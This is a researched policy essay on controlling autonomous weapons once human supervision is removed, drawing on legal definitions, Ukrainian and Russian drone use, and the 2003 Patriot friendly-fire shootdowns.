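# Controlling Autonomous Weapons Without Human Supervision

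## What autonomous weapons do and where people can control them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. An engagement is one attack on one target. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and mines, which need no operator once laid, go back centuries. Most military drones, however, still rely on a person to decide whether to attack.

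International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions. A commander who hands part of an attack to a machine keeps those duties and so needs control, meaning the ability to make the weapon's effects match what people intend and what the law allows. The familiar form of control is supervision, in which a person watches the weapon in operation and can approve, veto or stop its attacks. An unsupervised weapon is an autonomous weapon operating when nobody can approve, veto or stop its attacks, either because its users chose to send it out alone or because the radio link failed. Supervision is only one source of control, and most of the others come earlier in the attack.

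### One attack, from design to the end of the mission

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. It attacks air-defence radars, which it locates by the signals they emit. Because this task is simple, the Harpy is a good example to study. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, analyses it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

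Design comes first, often years before an attack. For the Harpy, people decide that the weapon will attack active hostile radars, assemble a library of the signatures of hostile air-defence systems, and set how confident a match must be before it attacks. The library is the Harpy's target profile, the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as marking a target. These choices apply to every later attack. A strict threshold makes the weapon pass over some real radars, while a loose one makes it attack emitters that nobody meant to hit. Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, proposed the profile as a basis for international rules because the weapon goes from sensing through analysis to force without a person. Designers also decide whether the weapon will have a radio link, a timer or an abort rule. Testers and legal reviewers can still send the design back.

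Planning for a particular operation follows. In NATO's targeting cycle, political guidance determines which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then find candidates, gather information on each, test the intelligence and validate the object as a lawful target. Just before the strike, operators confirm that the object they are about to attack is the one staff validated. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) uses this procedure to argue against treating the weapon as a lone agent, because people choose what kind of system to launch and compliance with the rules begins before execution. With a Harpy, planners choose the area and time and can take account of other emitters in the area. But they may not know where the radars are, in which case they cannot make the final check on any of them.

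Activation is the launch. If the weapon has no link, this is the last moment at which a person can affect the outcome.

The Harpy flies to its designated area, orbits and searches for emissions. When it detects one, it tries to identify the source by comparing the signal with the library. If the match is close enough, it selects that emitter as its target and dives. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy aborts. An essay in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, divides engagement further into aiming, ranking targets, timing the shot, homing and detonation. Over a working link, an operator could in principle step in at any of these points, by calling off the search, rejecting a match or stopping the dive. Without a link, the attack can be stopped only by the abort rule that an engineer wrote long before.

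The mission ends with a strike or when time or fuel runs out. Designers also decide what an unspent weapon does at that point. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders intend. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input. An unsupervised weapon can only terminate, because no operator is available to give input. Afterwards people can study what happened and reprogram the weapon for later attacks, and the directive requires proof before fielding that they can do this quickly.

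In the middle of this sequence, the machine takes over a task that is narrower than "the decision to kill" but legally important. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their objectives are military. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and individuation, which means confirming that this particular object is the one so classified. People can classify hostile radars as lawful targets before launch, but they cannot individuate a radar that the weapon has yet to find. In Sari's example, a person can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The machine does more in the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose seeker matches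 camera images against learned representations of target types, using visual features as a proxy for the legally relevant facts.

When a weapon chooses its own targets unsupervised, people decide the class of target and the weapon picks individual targets within it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, accepts that description but holds that machines cannot take over legal judgements. It says users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, so the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target before it has become one. Both positions put great weight on what people do before launch.

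### The Geneva definition and the American one

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, after three years of negotiation, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the outcome as an agreement among all 128 states parties.

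Under paragraph 25 of the Group's report, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components, and the combination must be "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes and criticises this definition.

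Hours before the adoption, the Group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record his understanding that "capable of" governs everything after it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On this reading, what a system was designed for does not matter, nor does its primary function. The Group had considered wording of that kind but did not adopt it. A weapon built to destroy radars would fall under the definition if its attack can kill the crew. So would a gun with an operator standing by, if it can find and fire on targets without that operator.

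Under the American policy, Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further intervention by an "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The two definitions differ in scope. The American directive also applies to non-lethal and non-kinetic force. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, and it excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities. Its definition omits the verb "identify", but this matters less than it seems because the glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Sari had urged the Geneva group to drop "identify", arguing that people and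 machines share that work in every real system, but the group kept it.

The sharper difference concerns intention. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage" targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. This includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, as long as crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The missile might well home in on something else, so a definition based only on what a weapon can do would have more trouble excluding it from the autonomous category.

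Both texts nevertheless make nearly the same distinction. People select the targets when they pick a particular formation of tanks, even if the weapon works out which tank to hit, but the weapon selects them when people pick only a class, such as one model of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original human choice still covers individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the swarm may hunt for them. Tan, writing in July 2026 during a 90-day Pentagon review of the directive, asked for the revised text to answer this.

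The Geneva wording now refers to a combination "operating together", where earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example in EJIL: Talk! of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Under the old wording, the station was not part of the weapon because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser. In a network where one sensor finds an object, another node confirms it and a third fires, the combination that makes up the weapon may change from attack to attack. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old. If Sari is right, people who want to test or limit such a weapon will first have to work out what belongs to it.

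### In, on and out of the loop

Older terms classify weapons by a person's role in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person orders it to. The American MQ-9 Reaper drone works this way. Scherer (2016) notes in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* that the Reaper takes off, selects a target and fires a missile only when its crew commands it to. The crew follows the mission through live video and flight data.

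With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can override it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun from the 1970s, defends ships against missiles. The crew sets the criteria and switches it to automatic, and it then detects, tracks and fires at anything that meets them. An operator can halt it, but incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to approve each burst. The Pentagon allows for this in Directive 3000.09, which requires special senior approval for most autonomous weapons but exempts supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other materiel.

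When a human is out of the loop, nobody takes part after the weapon is activated. The Harpy works this way, and so does a mine, though more crudely. A contact mine has a target profile of sorts, a certain pressure or touch, and responds to it whoever is there. Armies control mines mainly by choosing where to lay them and how long to leave them live. The directive excludes mines, but they show that even a very simple weapon can operate without any further control by the people who placed it.

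### Three things that "removing supervision" can mean

The image of the loop, though useful, doesn't distinguish between several things that a supervisor does. "Removing the human" may mean that nobody approves each attack, that nobody watches the weapon, or that nobody can stop it. Scherer makes a related distinction between direction (specifying what the weapon is to do, from its programming to battlefield orders), monitoring (observing it) and control in a narrow sense (intervening in real time). Approving a particular attack is a form of direction, but direction also includes everything people specify in advance, which still applies when supervision ends.

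| Weapon | Does a person approve each attack? | Does a person watch? | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper, link working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missile with homing submunitions | The group of targets, not each vehicle | No | No |
| Harpy | No | No | No |

People do not approve the Phalanx's targets, but they can watch it and stop it. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes a weapon with the opposite arrangement, an American missile called the ATACMS, designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles. A person chose the group, and each submunition then searched for a vehicle and attacked it without anyone intervening. The person therefore approved the individual targets only indirectly, and nobody could watch or stop the submunitions.

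An operator may also be able to watch a weapon but not stop it, or the reverse. Jamming acts on receivers, so an enemy who jams the drone's receiver may leave its video transmission intact, and the operator then sees an attack going wrong but can do nothing about it. If a munition has a recall code but no camera feed, people can stop it, but they will use the code only if they learn of the trouble in some other way. Scherer concludes that in combat, monitoring and intervention are a check on a weapon only when combined.

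Some weapons cannot attack after losing contact with their operators. A Reaper drone that loses its link is programmed to circle or fly home until the link returns, so people keep control of its weapons but give up the mission. An autonomous weapon built to keep operating under jamming can continue its mission, but people give up control of its attacks.

### "Meaningful human control" and the price of control

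The British NGO Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The standard requires people to keep enough understanding, judgement and power over attacks for their control to be real. States and scholars have disputed its content ever since, including whether people can satisfy it before launch or must do so during the attack. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan recounts that American diplomats in 2016 called this phrase deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats realistic testing, and functions that are adequately predictable and reliable, as essential for meaningful human control.

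Whatever the standard, those who deploy a weapon that picks its own targets have limited options, which Sari sets out in the Lieber Institute article. The weapon can return the decision to a person, but this slows the attack and defeats much of the purpose of using it. Its makers can leave the judgement to the machine, although most observers think current systems cannot weigh civilian harm. Or they can program it to break off whenever an attack would raise a legal question it cannot handle. This would make it considerably less useful, since it would have to break off even where only civilian property is at risk.

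A weapon without a communications link cannot pass a decision back to a person. Its users must rely on what they fixed before launch and on architectural control, meaning the limits, monitors and stop mechanisms built into the weapon. These controls can reduce function, which is how well the weapon does its military task, such as finding and hitting targets in time and despite jamming. A smaller search area holds fewer targets, and a weapon with a stricter threshold misses more of them. The question is which controls still work once nobody can approve, watch or stop an attack, and how much each one reduces function.

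## What armed forces gain by removing supervision

Supervision limits what a weapon can do in four ways. An enemy can jam the radio link or use it to find the operator. Some threats arrive faster than an operator can receive a signal and respond. One operator can handle only a few weapons at a time, and armies are short of trained operators. Autonomy eases all four problems, but some require giving up more supervision than others. If the link fails, supervision ends altogether. If a missile is too fast for an operator to approve each shot, the operator can still supervise the weapon, as with the Phalanx naval gun.

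Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies fly very large numbers of drones and constantly jam each other's. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in mid-2026, says drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Such figures come mostly from officials, soldiers and manufacturers, and seldom from controlled trials.

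### The radio link

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones send video to a pilot, who steers them into the target by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how Russia uses portable jammers to protect a valuable object within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres and larger equipment to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block the signal, which causes the most trouble at the end of the flight, when the drone descends towards its target.

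The usual remedy is terminal guidance, which takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and locks on to it. An onboard computer then tracks that object from frame to frame and steers towards it without the link. If the drone locks on from outside a portable jammer's radius, the jammer has little effect. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the attack may go unsupervised only briefly. ZIR System, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims its kit can operate autonomously from up to three kilometres away, a distance that would take nearly two minutes at the same speed.

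CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Its study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting a high figure. It counts an engagement as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a tank is likely to be hit, though not necessarily at its weakest point. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. The reported rate with autonomous navigation is roughly double what those pilots achieve.

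Even so, higher hit rates greatly reduce the number of drones an attacker needs. If each drone hits independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs on average 1/*p* drones for one hit. That is five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than one and a half at the higher ones, which fits CSIS's report that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, an attacker needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15 per cent, but only two at 75 per cent.

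Jamming accounts for an unknown part of this difference. Missions also fail because of pilot error, weather, terrain and fast targets, and terminal guidance helps with several of these. The failure rate of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore only an upper limit on the share of drones lost to jamming. Axe (2026) nevertheless argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. Terminal guidance spread to FPV drones in 2025 and in 2026 to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

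Jammers also interfere with satellite navigation, which is a separate problem. Ukrainian long-range drones can navigate by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, a Ukrainian ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026). AIN's *Autonomous Long-Range Weapons of the Russian Federation*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s. This kind of navigation guides a weapon to a place but does not choose a target there.

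The link can also endanger the operator, because an enemy with direction-finding equipment can trace a transmitter. Russia has reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators. Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told RBC-Ukraine in July 2025 that Ukraine wanted operators to work from any city in the country, with autonomy as the next stage. Moving operators to cities protects them without ending supervision, but it makes the weapon depend on a longer link.

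### Threats faster than the operator

Signals between an FPV drone and its pilot can lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS. In that time, a vehicle moving at 64 kilometres an hour travels 36 to 53 metres, so a pilot steering by video aims at a place the vehicle has left. An onboard tracker avoids this delay because the camera and the steering are in the same aircraft. ZIR System claims that its kit can hit targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour.

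Missile defence leaves even less time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. At three times that speed, it takes less than two seconds. In that time the Phalanx must track the missile, fire and correct its aim. A person who took three seconds to check the screen and press a button would use most of the time available against the slower missile and all of it against the faster one.

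Attack drones are slower than missiles but may arrive in large groups. Ukraine increasingly meets them with cheap interceptor drones. With AI assistance, the interceptors' success rates reach "as high as 95%", according to a photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026). The caption gives no source, and the figure describes the best results, not the average. AI-assisted interception is also still supervised, because Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify the target in the final stage.

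Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's Defense AI Center, told AP (2026), "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making," and called this a matter of survival. But he also said that the goal was efficiency and not "100% autonomy". An army can use software to find targets and pass them to a weapon faster while leaving the last decision to a person. The case for removing that person is much stronger when only a few seconds remain, as when a ship is under missile attack, than when a drone is following a truck along a road.

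### Too few operators

An FPV pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand and can fly only one drone at a time. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and has far fewer soldiers than Russia. Terminal guidance makes the job easier to learn. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, while the older skills took many hours of flying to learn. Soldiers can learn to lock on to an object in a day, but perhaps not to judge whether it is a lawful target.

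Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't necessarily reduce the need for operators. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack kept infantry out of danger, but people had to control all the machines remotely.

Armed forces need fewer operators only if each one can handle many weapons. Raytheon, which developed the control system, says a single operator directed a swarm of 130 real and 30 simulated drones in a 2021 exercise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The test had no enemy, and giving orders to a swarm is much easier than checking 160 separate targets. By early 2025, Ukraine had only experimented with swarms on a small scale, according to CSIS.

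Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planned Ukrainian battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step. If one person took five seconds to confirm each target and all 64 drones were ready at once, the last would wait more than five minutes. The army could add operators, let one confirmation cover a group of targets, or drop the confirmation. Only adding operators would keep a person's attention on every attack, but it would require the staff that the battery was supposed to save.

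*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people command autonomous weapons much as officers command subordinates. Under mission command, a leader sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. The paper argues that meaningful human control, as usually understood, assumes machines with little autonomy and operators who manage every step. The proposed model would let one person direct more weapons, provided the weapons can interpret and follow the orders.

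### Guidance to a target and choice of a target

The best-documented gains come from drones whose operators still choose the targets. According to CSIS, terminal guidance begins after the operator has confirmed the target, so the rise in hit rates shows little about how well a weapon would perform if it also had to choose the target. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) also found that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

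Guidance of this kind has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of that year's production. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). By the summer of 2026, Ukraine was using more than 10,000 of a single type, the American-made Hornet, in three months. The Hornet is a loitering munition with a range of over 200 kilometres. Most of its strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to an unnamed defence source in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

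It is less clear how far the Hornet selects its own targets. The defence publisher Janes lists it as capable of autonomously detecting, tracking and engaging targets, while The Strategist, an Australian policy site, describes "autonomous terminal lock guidance". Neither description establishes whether a person picked each truck. A Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes to their targets, which may simply mean that a person chose the destination before launch.

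Reports of weapons that chose their targets in combat are much rarer, and the earliest widely discussed one is still disputed. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, in which forces allied with the internationally recognised government used drones against Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 and described it as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or that one had killed anyone. STM, the manufacturer, said the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The case is therefore weak evidence of autonomous killing, although many accounts treat it as the first instance.

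The most dramatic claim from Ukraine comes from one man with a commercial interest, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications and used onboard AI to find and strike targets without human input. Kokhanovskyy said operators later flew other drones to the area and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy says in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that his company has not repeated it.

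Fedorov's account carries more weight because he had run the defence ministry. He told Kramer in July 2026 that Ukraine had used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. The tests seem to conflict with the ministry's rules, which prohibit fully autonomous operation. Fedorov gave no results, so his account shows little more than that Ukraine has tried such a weapon in combat.

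On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators who examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said listed the kinds of object the drone was to attack. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises this evidence from a New York Times investigation. *Russia Is Using Autonomous "Molniya" Drones En Masse* (Kostenko, 2026) reports that, three days before the strike, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" warned of mass use of autonomous Molniyas in the city.

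The evidence comes from only one side in the war, and the reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones but published no photographs of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but they do not show that the drone selected its own target, since a weapon flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The claim that it did depends on the Ukrainian interpretation of the code.

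If that reading is right, people and the machine shared the choice of target. Operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, and it was to pick out an object there, such as a propane tank. The American directive might treat this much like a missile that picks one battle tank from a formation a person selected. The drone's ability to find and attack such an object unaided would matter more under the Geneva definition, as its chair reads it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of its target. The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from poor flying, not a misidentified target. Without a link to the drone, nobody could have corrected its course or called off the attack.

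Russia may well expand such experiments. According to a study by Bondar, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), it tests available AI tools in combat and then scales up those that work. Ukrainian intelligence also reports, according to AIN, that Russia has cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of Nvidia computer in one new missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, but that type of computer can be used for navigation alone.

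Public accounts of military AI in the Middle East mostly concern systems that help people find targets. Small Wars Journal places the Iran war in this category and explains that, under current American concepts of operation, AI may detect, identify or rank targets while a person makes the final decision. These concepts describe what forces intend to do and do not prove what happened in each strike.

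Claims about a "first" autonomous killing also depend on whether mines count as autonomous weapons. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy explains in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that the new development is a drone that adapts to its surroundings and selects a target nobody determined beforehand. As of late 2026, the evidence indicates that Ukraine and Russia have tried such drones in combat a few times, while drones that guide themselves to targets people have chosen are very widely used.

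### Keeping the operator connected

An army facing jamming can still supervise a drone by controlling it through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it in flight. The cable carries the video and the commands, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them, and there is no radio control signal for an enemy to trace. The pilot can watch the target until impact and call off the attack at any moment. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) describes a Ukrainian exhibition where such drones were among the weapons on show.

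Some soldiers prefer fibre-optic drones to AI. Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that he expected them to become more common. His unit had tested AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The makers of the VGI-9, a widely used guidance kit, told CSIS that it could strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but a maximum speed is little evidence of how well the kit handles a vehicle that bounces and turns.

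The fibre cable adds weight, can snag or break, and ends the flight when it runs out. These limits are acceptable for a short-range FPV drone but not for a Hornet that flies 200 kilometres. Each drone still needs a pilot, so the cable doesn't help an army that is short of operators, and it doesn't help a person react faster to a missile.

Better radios can partly restore the link between operator and drone at longer distances. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its X2 reconnaissance drone had failed under Russian jamming because it used fixed frequencies. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, the company developed the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellites. Jammers are improving too, so an army using these radios still has to decide what a drone should do if the link fails.

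### When a commander cannot predict the weapon

A high hit rate is of limited use if a commander doesn't know what the weapon will hit. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "Everything it sees will be killed." A commander could use such a drone only where everyone and everything in the area was a lawful target, and where no friendly soldiers would enter before it ran out of power. On a front where units move and civilians remain in towns, few places may meet those conditions for long. A remotely piloted drone with a lower hit rate could then be more useful, because its operator can fly it into an area where civilians or friendly soldiers are present and decide not to strike.

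Kokhanovskyy's drones also sent back no video, so his team had to fly others in to find out what had happened. Without that second flight, a commander would not have known whether to attack again. The missing footage also matters in the longer term, because target-recognition software needs frequent updates as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Ukraine trains such software on a library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos, according to Kramer. An unsupervised drone that transmits nothing adds nothing to that library unless someone recovers it. At Zaporizhzhia, the enemy recovered the drones and read their data.

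Under the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, commanders decide how much to delegate by how far they trust a subordinate's competence at the particular task. Trust earned for one task does not carry over to another. In the same way, a commander could trust a drone to follow a truck in open country but not to find trucks in a town. A commander who does not trust the drone with a task will confine it to empty ground or assign someone to watch it, and so lose some of the range or staff time that autonomy was meant to provide.

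## How much control a human supervisor provides

A human supervisor adds control over a weapon only by stopping a larger share of its wrong attacks than of its right ones. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor who stops half the wrong attacks and 5 per cent of the right ones prevents 10 mistakes but also blocks 49 good attacks. A supervisor who approves everything prevents no mistakes. One who rejects a tenth of the proposals at random prevents, on average, 2 mistakes and blocks 98 good attacks, and the commander could get the same result by using the weapon less. To do better than chance, a supervisor needs information that the machine lacks, time to use it, attention, and a working way to stop an attack.

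### How supervision fails

In May 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. The crew could have called off the attack, but they couldn't tell from the coordinates that the building was an embassy. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, discusses the case in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) and argues that for planned targets like this one, people exercise the most meaningful control when they approve the target, not when they release the bomb.

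Software can also keep information from a supervisor. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that software may narrow the options before a commander sees them, so the commander doesn't know there was a choice. This differs from cases where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

Supervisors often have little time, too. Cummings estimates that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. Judging whether a target is hostile takes much longer, and people in a hurry do it badly. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A supervisor who has to judge a machine's target that quickly may make the same mistake.

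Supervisors become less attentive when nothing happens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an American general asking how to keep air-defence crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Giving the crew more to do does not solve this problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that operators grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention.

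The control may fail because a jammer has cut the link. Even when the link works, the control can fail if the operator misunderstands what it will do, as happened with an American Patriot unit in 2003.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

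In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent out the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no answer. The crew then fired, killing both men on board the jet, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

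The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry blamed many things at once:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, when they should have matched the known Iraqi threat.
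- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The American inquiry gave a narrower account. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The crew had the power to hold fire and a minute to use it, but they had no source of information that could have contradicted the symbol on the screen.

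After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

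*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's account, which differs from Hawley's. In it, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident after hearing the others' reports, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. If this account is right, three teams checked the target and all made the same mistake. Hawley's account would instead mean that nobody decided to fire and that the step commanders had added as a safeguard set off the attack.

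*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, but the Army did not teach operators this. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with so little training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied".

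The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

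The board called for more operator control, but it also judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect removed the Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission to fire does. The coalition suffered no harm from the decision because no more missiles came.

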